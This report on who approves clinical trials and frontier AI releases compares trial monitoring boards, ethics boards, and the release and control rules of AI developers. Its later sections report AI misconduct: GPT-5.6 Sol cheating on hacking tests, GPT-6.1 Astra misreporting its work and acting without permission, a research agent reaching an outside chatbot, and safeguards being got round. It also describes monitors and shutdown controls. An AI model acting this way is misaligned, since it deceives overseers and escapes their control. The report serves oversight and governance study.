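### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A board that checks the results several times has more chances to be fooled by luck. Suppose a treatment does nothing. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance that one test at the end of a trial will wrongly find a difference. If the board applies the same test at five equally spaced looks and stops at the first positive result, that chance rises to about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.

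In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a correction that makes the early tests very strict and the last one almost normal. Let z be the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance. An ordinary 5% test requires a z of at least 1.96. With five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming limit at look number k is

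2.04 × √(5/k).

The limits are therefore 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Together they bring the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%.

Suppose a trial has two equal groups and will end after 400 deaths, with a look at the data after every 80. If the treatment does nothing, the standard error of the gap in deaths between the groups is roughly the square root of the number of deaths so far. The required gap at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k) × √(80k), which is about 41 deaths at every look. The table gives the smallest split that would stop the trial. The last column gives the p-value that O'Brien and Fleming's method requires, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the treatment does nothing.

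| Look | Deaths so far | Ordinary test each time | O'Brien–Fleming | p-value required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 49 to 31 | 61 to 19 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 160 | 93 to 67 | 101 to 59 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 240 | 136 to 104 | 141 to 99 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 320 | 178 to 142 | 181 to 139 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 400 | 220 to 180 | 221 to 179 | 0.041 |

Under these limits, the four early looks change the split required at the end by only one death, but the board will stop early only for an overwhelming result. An alternative by Stuart Pocock uses the same limit, 2.41, at all five looks. It would stop this trial at 51 to 29 on the first look, but would require 225 to 175 on the last. The stricter early limits seem preferable when a positive result will change how doctors treat everyone, because early estimates are unstable and a trial that stops on a lucky streak will exaggerate the benefit.

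Boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If the board in the example used the ordinary limit of 1.96 whenever the treatment group was doing worse, it would wrongly stop about 7% of trials of treatments that do nothing. Little would be lost, since those treatments have no benefit. It would also occasionally stop a trial of a good treatment after a run of bad luck, which is more serious. A board may want firmer evidence of a side effect if the treatment appears to be saving lives.

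### The heart drugs that raised the death rate

In the 1980s doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with these heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, but nobody knew whether suppressing them prevented deaths. The US government's heart institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out. The trial compared three drugs with a placebo and included only patients whose heartbeats had already improved on one of the drugs.

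The monitoring board reviewed the results in April 1989. Over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo, according to *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators stopped using both drugs in the trial and published the figures that August.

An individual doctor could not have noticed that patients on the drugs were dying at a higher rate. A doctor would expect one or two deaths in a group of 20 patients on the drugs, and about one death in every two groups of 20 on a placebo. The ethics boards could not have known about the difference either when they approved the trial, because the trial was meant to find out how the drugs affected the death rate.

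The case also shows why boards use different limits for harm and benefit. The 56 to 22 split totals 78 deaths, close to the 80 at the first look in the table. If the split had favored the drug, it would not have met the O'Brien–Fleming limit for declaring that the drug saves lives. Yet few people would want to keep giving patients a drug that had been followed by two and a half times as many deaths as a placebo.

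Later data confirmed the decision. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo. Irregular heartbeats caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on a placebo, according to *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Other heart problems caused 17 deaths on the drugs and 5 on a placebo.

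The board did not have to end the whole trial. The third drug, moricizine, had not contributed to the extra deaths, and the researchers went on testing it in patients more likely to have serious irregular heartbeats (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They also stopped that study early, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug.

This is strong evidence for letting someone see the unblinded results. It is weaker evidence that a recommendation works as well as a veto, because the sponsor was a public agency with no commercial reason to reject the advice.

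### AstraZeneca's vaccine figures

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had prevented 79% of symptomatic cases in a trial of more than 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The figure came from a planned interim analysis of 141 cases, with data up to 17 February. The monitoring board, which had seen later data, wrote to the company and the US government agencies involved that the announcement relied on outdated and potentially misleading results. Newspapers that obtained the letter reported that the board put the vaccine's efficacy between 69% and 74%.

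Shortly after midnight, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases published a statement about the board's concern. Within two days, AstraZeneca released a fuller analysis, estimating the vaccine's efficacy at 76% based on 190 cases.

The difference was small, and the vaccine was useful by any of these figures. AstraZeneca could also say that it had reported the analysis it had planned. Still, the board thought the company had chosen the more flattering number, and it could not force a correction. Its influence came from being able to complain to someone outside the company who was willing to publish the complaint.

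The board could do this easily because the institute had appointed it to oversee several vaccine trials. A company usually appoints the board for its own trial, and the FDA suggests that sponsors and members sign agreements to keep interim results confidential. Confidentiality is necessary to protect the trial, but it could make a worried member hesitate to call a regulator. A board's charter, which sets out its procedures, could prevent this by stating when members may contact the FDA directly.

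### Thirty boards for one study

A trial at thirty hospitals may need approval from thirty ethics boards. Each board can block the study only at its own hospital, so this is not a proceed-by-all rule, under which one refusal would stop the whole trial.

If the study is bad and each board has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it, an average of six of the thirty hospitals would go ahead. If a single board decided for all of them, there would be a 20% chance that all thirty went ahead, which also averages six. The other 29 reviews therefore don't reduce the average number of hospitals that go ahead. They could still help if the study needed more than six hospitals to recruit enough patients, or if one board's refusal led the others to look again. Both benefits depend on the boards making different mistakes, but all the boards read the same protocol, the researchers' plan for running the study.

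Jerry Menikoff, who then led the US office that oversees the protection of research participants, argued in 2010 that having many boards could make participants less safe. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* summarises his article as arguing that multiple reviews diffuse responsibility and may expose participants to undue risks. If each board in the example became less careful and approved the bad study 30% of the time, nine hospitals would run it instead of six. A local board also has little bargaining power, because the organisers can drop one hospital more easily than rewrite a protocol that 29 others have accepted.

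Boards disagree with each other. Lee Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had sent one observational study to 43 veterans' hospitals. One board exempted it from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. The board that exempted the study and the one that rejected it can't both have been right. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* cites other research that found contradictory decisions, and some that found duplicate reviews may make studies less likely to meet ethical standards.

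There is less evidence that ethics boards cause most of the delay. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a US health department (HHS) plan to speed up trials, puts the delay from ethics approval, contract negotiation and other requirements at up to 13 months. That is the maximum for all of them combined, and the plan elsewhere identifies budgets and contracts as key barriers. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 14 hospitals took an average of 45 days to submit the same study to their boards, which approved it in 14 days. The hospitals then needed another 30 days to start, so the boards accounted for about a sixth of the time. But the study was about how to improve care, and boards would probably take longer to review a risky drug trial.

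### Moving to a single board

The main alternative is for one board to review the study for every hospital. Since 2018, the National Institutes of Health has required this for most of the multi-site studies it funds, and in 2020 the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cooperative Research* extended the requirement to most other federally supported research at more than one US institution.

The best-known measurement comes from the central board that the National Cancer Institute set up for its cancer trials. A 2010 study found that hospitals using the board completed reviews about 34 days faster and with about six fewer hours of staff time. The hospitals had chosen whether to join, so some of the difference may be because those that joined were better organised. Researchers have measured speed and staff time much more often than safety. *The SMART IRB platform* describes the complaint that duplicate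 reviews delay research without demonstrable benefit to participants, but nobody has clearly shown that a single review makes participants safer either.

A single board also has drawbacks. If it misses a danger, every hospital repeats the mistake. It may know little about a particular hospital's patients or staff, and each hospital still has to give it that information and carry out its decisions. A sensible compromise would be to let one board decide for all hospitals but require it to answer their serious objections in writing.

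Company-funded trials that the FDA regulates are not yet subject to the requirement unless they also have federal support. The FDA proposed extending the requirement to them in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). In its economic analysis, the agency forecast lower costs, earlier starts and fewer conflicting decisions to reconcile. In June 2026 HHS said only that the FDA was "considering rulemaking". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that rulemaking can take more than a year, and Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) still called the rule potential in July.

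The guidance on monitoring boards is also being revised. The FDA's 2024 draft would replace its 2006 guidance but is still not final, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. The National Institutes of Health is updating its 1998 monitoring policy.

### Choosing and paying the reviewer

A company running a trial can often pay a commercial ethics board to review it. These boards reviewed about a quarter of American research on experimental drugs in 2012 and about half in 2021. They have advantages over a university's own board, including full-time staff and no stake in the university's grants. But a commercial board that often rejects trials may lose customers.

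In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested three commercial ethics boards by submitting a study of a made-up surgical gel from a fictitious company. Two boards rejected the study and one approved it, which shows that approval can depend on which board a company picks. Three boards are too few to measure how often commercial boards fail, and the investigators did not send the same study to university boards for comparison.

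A company whose study is rejected may also be able to submit it to another board, even though its managers can't overrule the first one. This weakens the one-way veto and makes a bad study more likely to get through, as when either of two reviewers can approve alone. The FDA considered requiring companies to tell a board about earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006. If the FDA requires a single board for each trial, the choice of that board will matter even more. For federally supported studies, the funding agency either chooses the board or has to approve the lead institution's choice, which is a useful safeguard.

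Sponsors have a similar influence over monitoring boards. The FDA says members should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. It also warns against choosing people with strong views about the treatment. That warning is reasonable, but the sponsor vets the candidates and could use it to exclude a well-informed critic. Members who earn regular fees from serving on these boards may also want sponsors to find them easy to work with.

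The strictest definition of independence would exclude most people who understand the disease, since they have usually worked with the companies that make drugs for it. The FDA therefore lets sponsors and investigators share what they know in open sessions but keeps them away from the comparative results. It also wants the board's charter to set out how members can be removed or the board disbanded, and how the FDA will learn the reasons. That makes it harder for a sponsor to quietly dismiss a board that is about to recommend stopping the trial.

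## Who must approve the release of a frontier AI model

AI developers mostly write their own rules about who must agree before they release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some rules require joint approval, while others provide only for advice. Rules may also let a board or committee veto a release that would otherwise go ahead.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed rules. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which appears to be the latest, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's main rules are in Appendix B of its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework when it published *Path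 to Astra* on 1 September, and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also agree if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Who can stop a release? | Anyone whose agreement it needs | The chief executive or designee, and the board |
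| Who appoints them? | The policy does not specify who appoints the officer. The Trust can choose most of the board | Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| What evidence do they see? | A risk report, with comments from staff and sometimes outsiders | Reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, with the advisory group's recommendation |
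| What if they disagree? | No rule | Leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision |
| What if a released model turns out to be dangerous? | No procedure for withdrawing it | A review of the safeguards, with a fast track for emergencies |

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy. Every three to six months, the company's experts draft a risk report on its public models and some that only staff use. They collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders, then send the report and the criticism to the chief executive and the officer. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial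 stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors.

The policy appears to require approval from both the chief executive and the officer, since the officer's duties include approving release decisions. It has no rule for disagreements between them, but the natural reading is that the release does not go ahead. The officer also makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, which could include this one. But if the chief executive can dismiss the officer, requiring the officer's approval offers much less protection than it seems to.

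The two officials approve a report, not each release. If Anthropic releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the formal approval steps apply only to full reports. For a release between reports, the main safeguard is the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and people could disagree about which decisions are relevant.

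Outside reviewers can comment on a report but cannot block anything. Anthropic must commission a full review if the report covers models that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust can each trigger this requirement by judging the omissions important. The Trust can also request a review of any report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. It gained both powers in April 2026, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to publish their comments, so their criticism may arrive after the decision.

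### When competitors' risks are part of the case

Anthropic may argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. It calls this marginal risk analysis. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to release the model, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report, which raises the number of approvals needed from two to four.

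Requiring more approvals is sensible when a developer justifies a release by pointing to its competitors. This argument resembles the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, and every developer can use it at the same time. It is also most tempting when a company fears falling behind, which is when its chief executive is under the most pressure to release.

The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they determine whether they need anyone else's consent. The board and the Trust would still receive the report and could object, but perhaps too late. The fourth approval may add less than the third, since the Trust can choose most of the directors and may want much the same things.

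OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Nobody beyond the usual decision-maker has to agree that OpenAI has met these conditions.

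The people who approve Anthropic's releases now have more discretion than before. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has relied more on arguments about whether the benefits justify the risks. People can reasonably disagree about such arguments, so it matters more who must approve a release.

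### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, examines a model's risks before release. It first receives a report on the model's abilities, based largely on automated tests, and can ask for more evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the group also assesses a report on its safeguards. It can then recommend release or stronger safeguards, or ask for further tests.

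The final decision belongs to OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can also decide without the group, which according to Appendix B "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The group therefore advises on releases but cannot veto them. It decides some other questions, such as whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

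Advice can still prevent mistakes, depending on how often leaders overrule it. Suppose that leaders and advisers each wrongly favour releasing a dangerous model 20% of the time, independently of each other. Giving the advisers a veto would reduce the chance of a wrong release from 20% to 4%. If leaders instead overrule half of the advisers' objections, the chance is 12%, the same as if both groups had to approve but their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Advice would work better than this if leaders listen more carefully when the danger is greater, as they may. They may also overrule advisers more often when a launch is commercially important.

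The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the group. The group, which now only advises, would then share the power to approve a release with leadership. But leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so it could replace people who objected too often. The group's veto would be a stronger check if someone else made the appointments.

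### A committee with a veto in reserve

The Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under Appendix B, the committee can review decisions and demand information from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions the two officials obtained. The group thinks the most important is a requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. That should prevent directors from weighing a danger against profit,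 though they could still persuade themselves that a fast release serves the mission.

OpenAI also agreed that the committee could require further safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair was to sit on the foundation's board but not the corporation's, with a right to observe the corporation's meetings. Because OpenAI made these commitments to two state attorneys general, it would find them harder to abandon than a policy it wrote for itself.

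Still, Appendix B does not require leadership to wait for the committee's approval, so the committee's veto protects only against releases it examines in time. In the example above, a committee that was as reliable as the advisers but examined one release in four would reduce the chance of a wrong release only from 20% to 16%. It would do better if it chose the most dangerous models to examine, as a sensible committee presumably would.

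OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, added earlier checks. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes. This is useful because a model that employees use can reach the internet and the company's own systems well before the public has access. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that the committee oversees the decisions at each stage and the advisory group may check them, so the group doesn't necessarily review every move.

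Employees can also propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident. If people disagree about whether to disclose it, the advisory group decides. The group therefore has more formal power over whether OpenAI discloses an incident than over whether it releases a dangerous model.

### Stopping a model after approval

OpenAI's Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If the Control Room fails, output from frontier research models also stops. Work pauses automatically if monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

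Deciding to stop an AI system can take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research agent exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. In such cases, pausing the work automatically and letting people decide whether to resume it is safer than waiting for their decision before pausing.

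The rules for models already released are much vaguer. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards. In an emergency, the advisory group can use a fast track, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. Anthropic's policy lets the company pause a model's deployment whenever it chooses, but sets out no procedure for withdrawing one. Neither company's rules let a named safety official take a released model offline alone while others decide what to do.

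Both companies could fairly easily add such a power for models that run on computers they control, though a mistaken halt would hurt customers who rely on the model. It would not work if a developer had published the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a veto is useful only before such a release.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

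METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies commonly include some form of oversight, but the approach differs from policy to policy. The four frameworks below date from 2025, and companies revise them often, so some details may have changed.

Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to joint approval. If a model reaches a critical level of capability, the company can make it generally available only after a corporate governance body accepts the safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptable. An earlier version of the framework gave three internal councils as examples. Their members work for Google, so the second approval comes from inside the company.

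At Microsoft, staff test a model before and after adding safeguards and make a recommendation. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then decide whether to release it. Meta's framework is similar, with a group of senior leaders who can approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The framework does not give each of these leaders a veto.

xAI assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers and says it may temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. That is a clearer provision for withdrawal than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But xAI's framework does not appear to require a second person's approval before release, and naming an owner for a risk does not give that owner the power to block anything.

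None of the four frameworks seems to include a rule for what happens when the decision-makers are split.

### What European and Californian rules require

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter must decide, using criteria it sets in advance, whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, it must take appropriate measures, which can include holding back, restricting or withdrawing the model. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter.

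The code also requires a supervisory body, such as a board committee, to oversee the risks and executives to manage them. The executive who supports and monitors this work should not also run the research or product development that creates the risks. This separates duties, but it does not require two people to approve a release.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that they do so. The law does not specify who makes the decision, so a company can comply with a single decision-maker as long as it describes the process honestly.

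OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to address both sets of rules. For the EU, the framework gives oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland, a subsidiary that would be in a weak position to resist its parent. It refers readers to Appendix B for details of who approves releases. It is unclear whether this reference makes Appendix B enforceable in California. Anthropic says it deals with such laws in separate documents, so its two-signature rule may remain voluntary.

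Developers can also change their rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group advises on changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and leadership decides. OpenAI's leaders can therefore rewrite the rules that govern their own powers, although the board can reverse their decisions and they remain subject to the commitments made in 2025. Anthropic's procedure is stronger because the two signatories need the board's agreement.

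### Two people to reach the weights

AI companies use dual control most literally to protect model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. OpenAI lists multi-party approval among the controls on access to its unreleased weights, along with encryption and detailed logs.

In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned that nobody would have permanent, high-level access to its model weights. An employee who needed access would use a hardware security key, give a reason and get approval, and would then receive temporary access with the fewest permissions necessary. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to the weights as part of a stronger set of protections.

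The second person here checks only whether a colleague has a legitimate reason for access, much as a missile officer checks whether an order is genuine. They don't have to judge whether the model is safe to release. The rule should work well against a careless employee or an outsider who has stolen one person's login, but it is weaker against two employees who conspire or one who can get around the system. That same May, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand, reasoning that few employees could steal a model and that they added little to the risks in question.

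Anthropic recommends much stricter controls for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. It thinks a developer should then be able to show that even a malicious insider could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. It says the controls should restrict the chief executive too. It does not promise to meet this standard if its competitors do not.

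## How release approvals have worked in practice

Microsoft and OpenAI tried joint approval before Anthropic or OpenAI had published any rules for releasing models. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and built OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most powerful models before release.

### The joint safety board

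In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before OpenAI had released the model and without the board's approval. Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft at first denied the test had happened, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

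The board's approval was apparently only a rule, with no physical safeguard like missile keys placed twelve feet apart so that one officer cannot turn both. Microsoft had access to the model and owned the search engine, so it could run the test alone.

OpenAI's own directors also knew too little about tests and approvals. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman did not tell them about the test in India. He told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

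In 2023, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo needed the board's approval at all. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the company's legal department had said it did not. Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, who denied saying this. The story comes from material that Altman's critics gathered for the directors before the directors briefly dismissed him that November, so it may leave out his side, and there may have been a misunderstanding. Because a board cannot refuse a model it never reviews, a simple precaution would be to let only the board grant exemptions, in writing.

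### OpenAI's Astra models

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also concluded that its new safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that by 3 September the company had released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations.

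OpenAI had some good evidence for the second conclusion. In one test, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left them an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat 56% of the time when OpenAI removed its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%. Outsiders helped look for weaknesses, but OpenAI chose the tests and decided what result was good enough.

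Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even if that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

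OpenAI does not seem to have said who made the decision. Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the outcome, but the company's written rules give the final decision to its leadership. The case is good evidence that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. Nobody has reported that safety staff and leadership disagreed here, so the case doesn't show what happens when safety staff object and leadership still wants to go ahead.

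Stopping the release of GPT-6.1 probably did OpenAI little harm. Customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. Approvers have reason to be strict when a better model is nearly ready, because wrongly rejecting a release then does little harm.

### Doubts among the staff

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Some of her more than two dozen sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understood the risks feared that executives would put profit before safety.

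An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't be used to estimate what share of employees agree with them. Neither company's rules give employees a vote on a release, so their doubts can affect one only if the people who sign off on it hear those doubts and take them seriously.

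OpenAI has also changed who assesses the risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which studied whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this and said, in a statement added to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The newspaper and the company agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks. Constantin objects that no single team has an overall view of the risks.

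Whether this matters depends largely on Jain, who can look for dangers that involve several risks at once. But the specialists all report to Jain, so pressure on Jain could affect the whole assessment.

In October, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they followed the company's norms at the time. They argue that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They do not claim that OpenAI dismissed them for opposing a release, and this is only their account. Even so, if staff cannot tell which contacts with outside experts are allowed, they may stop passing on information that an independent approver needs.

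### Outside bodies

Apparently no outside body in the United States or the European Union has to approve a frontier model before its release. Several can advise, and governments can intervene afterwards.

| Outside body | What it can do | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| US government, through export controls | Order a developer to cut off foreign users | Halt after release |
| European Commission | Evaluate a model, and have it restricted or withdrawn | Halt after release |
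| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body | Test models that developers choose to submit | Advice |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Study agreed questions inside the company and publish findings | Advice |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Audit safety at six companies | Advice, as far as anyone has announced |

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, but did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no reliable way to check nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the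 law firm Greenberg Traurig advises other developers to consider whether they need a reliable way to check users' nationality.

According to *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, the order came about after another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions, but did not explain why or say what had changed to make the model safe.

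The episode shows that a developer can take a model offline within a day if it runs on the developer's own computers. But nobody had settled in advance what evidence would justify a halt or what Anthropic would have to do to end it. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether the government stopped a real danger or made a mistake.

The European Commission's powers have a firmer legal basis. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need its permission to release a model. As of early December, it does not appear to have required a developer to withdraw one.

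Testing before release is voluntary in the United States, where developers can submit models to CAISI and stop doing so at any time. Private evaluators also depend on the developer's cooperation. The research organisation METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The report states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

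### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The first phase began in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

Apollo has made the largest published commitment. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire will study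 what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's project looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo's terms for publishing are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

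Access is more limited than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

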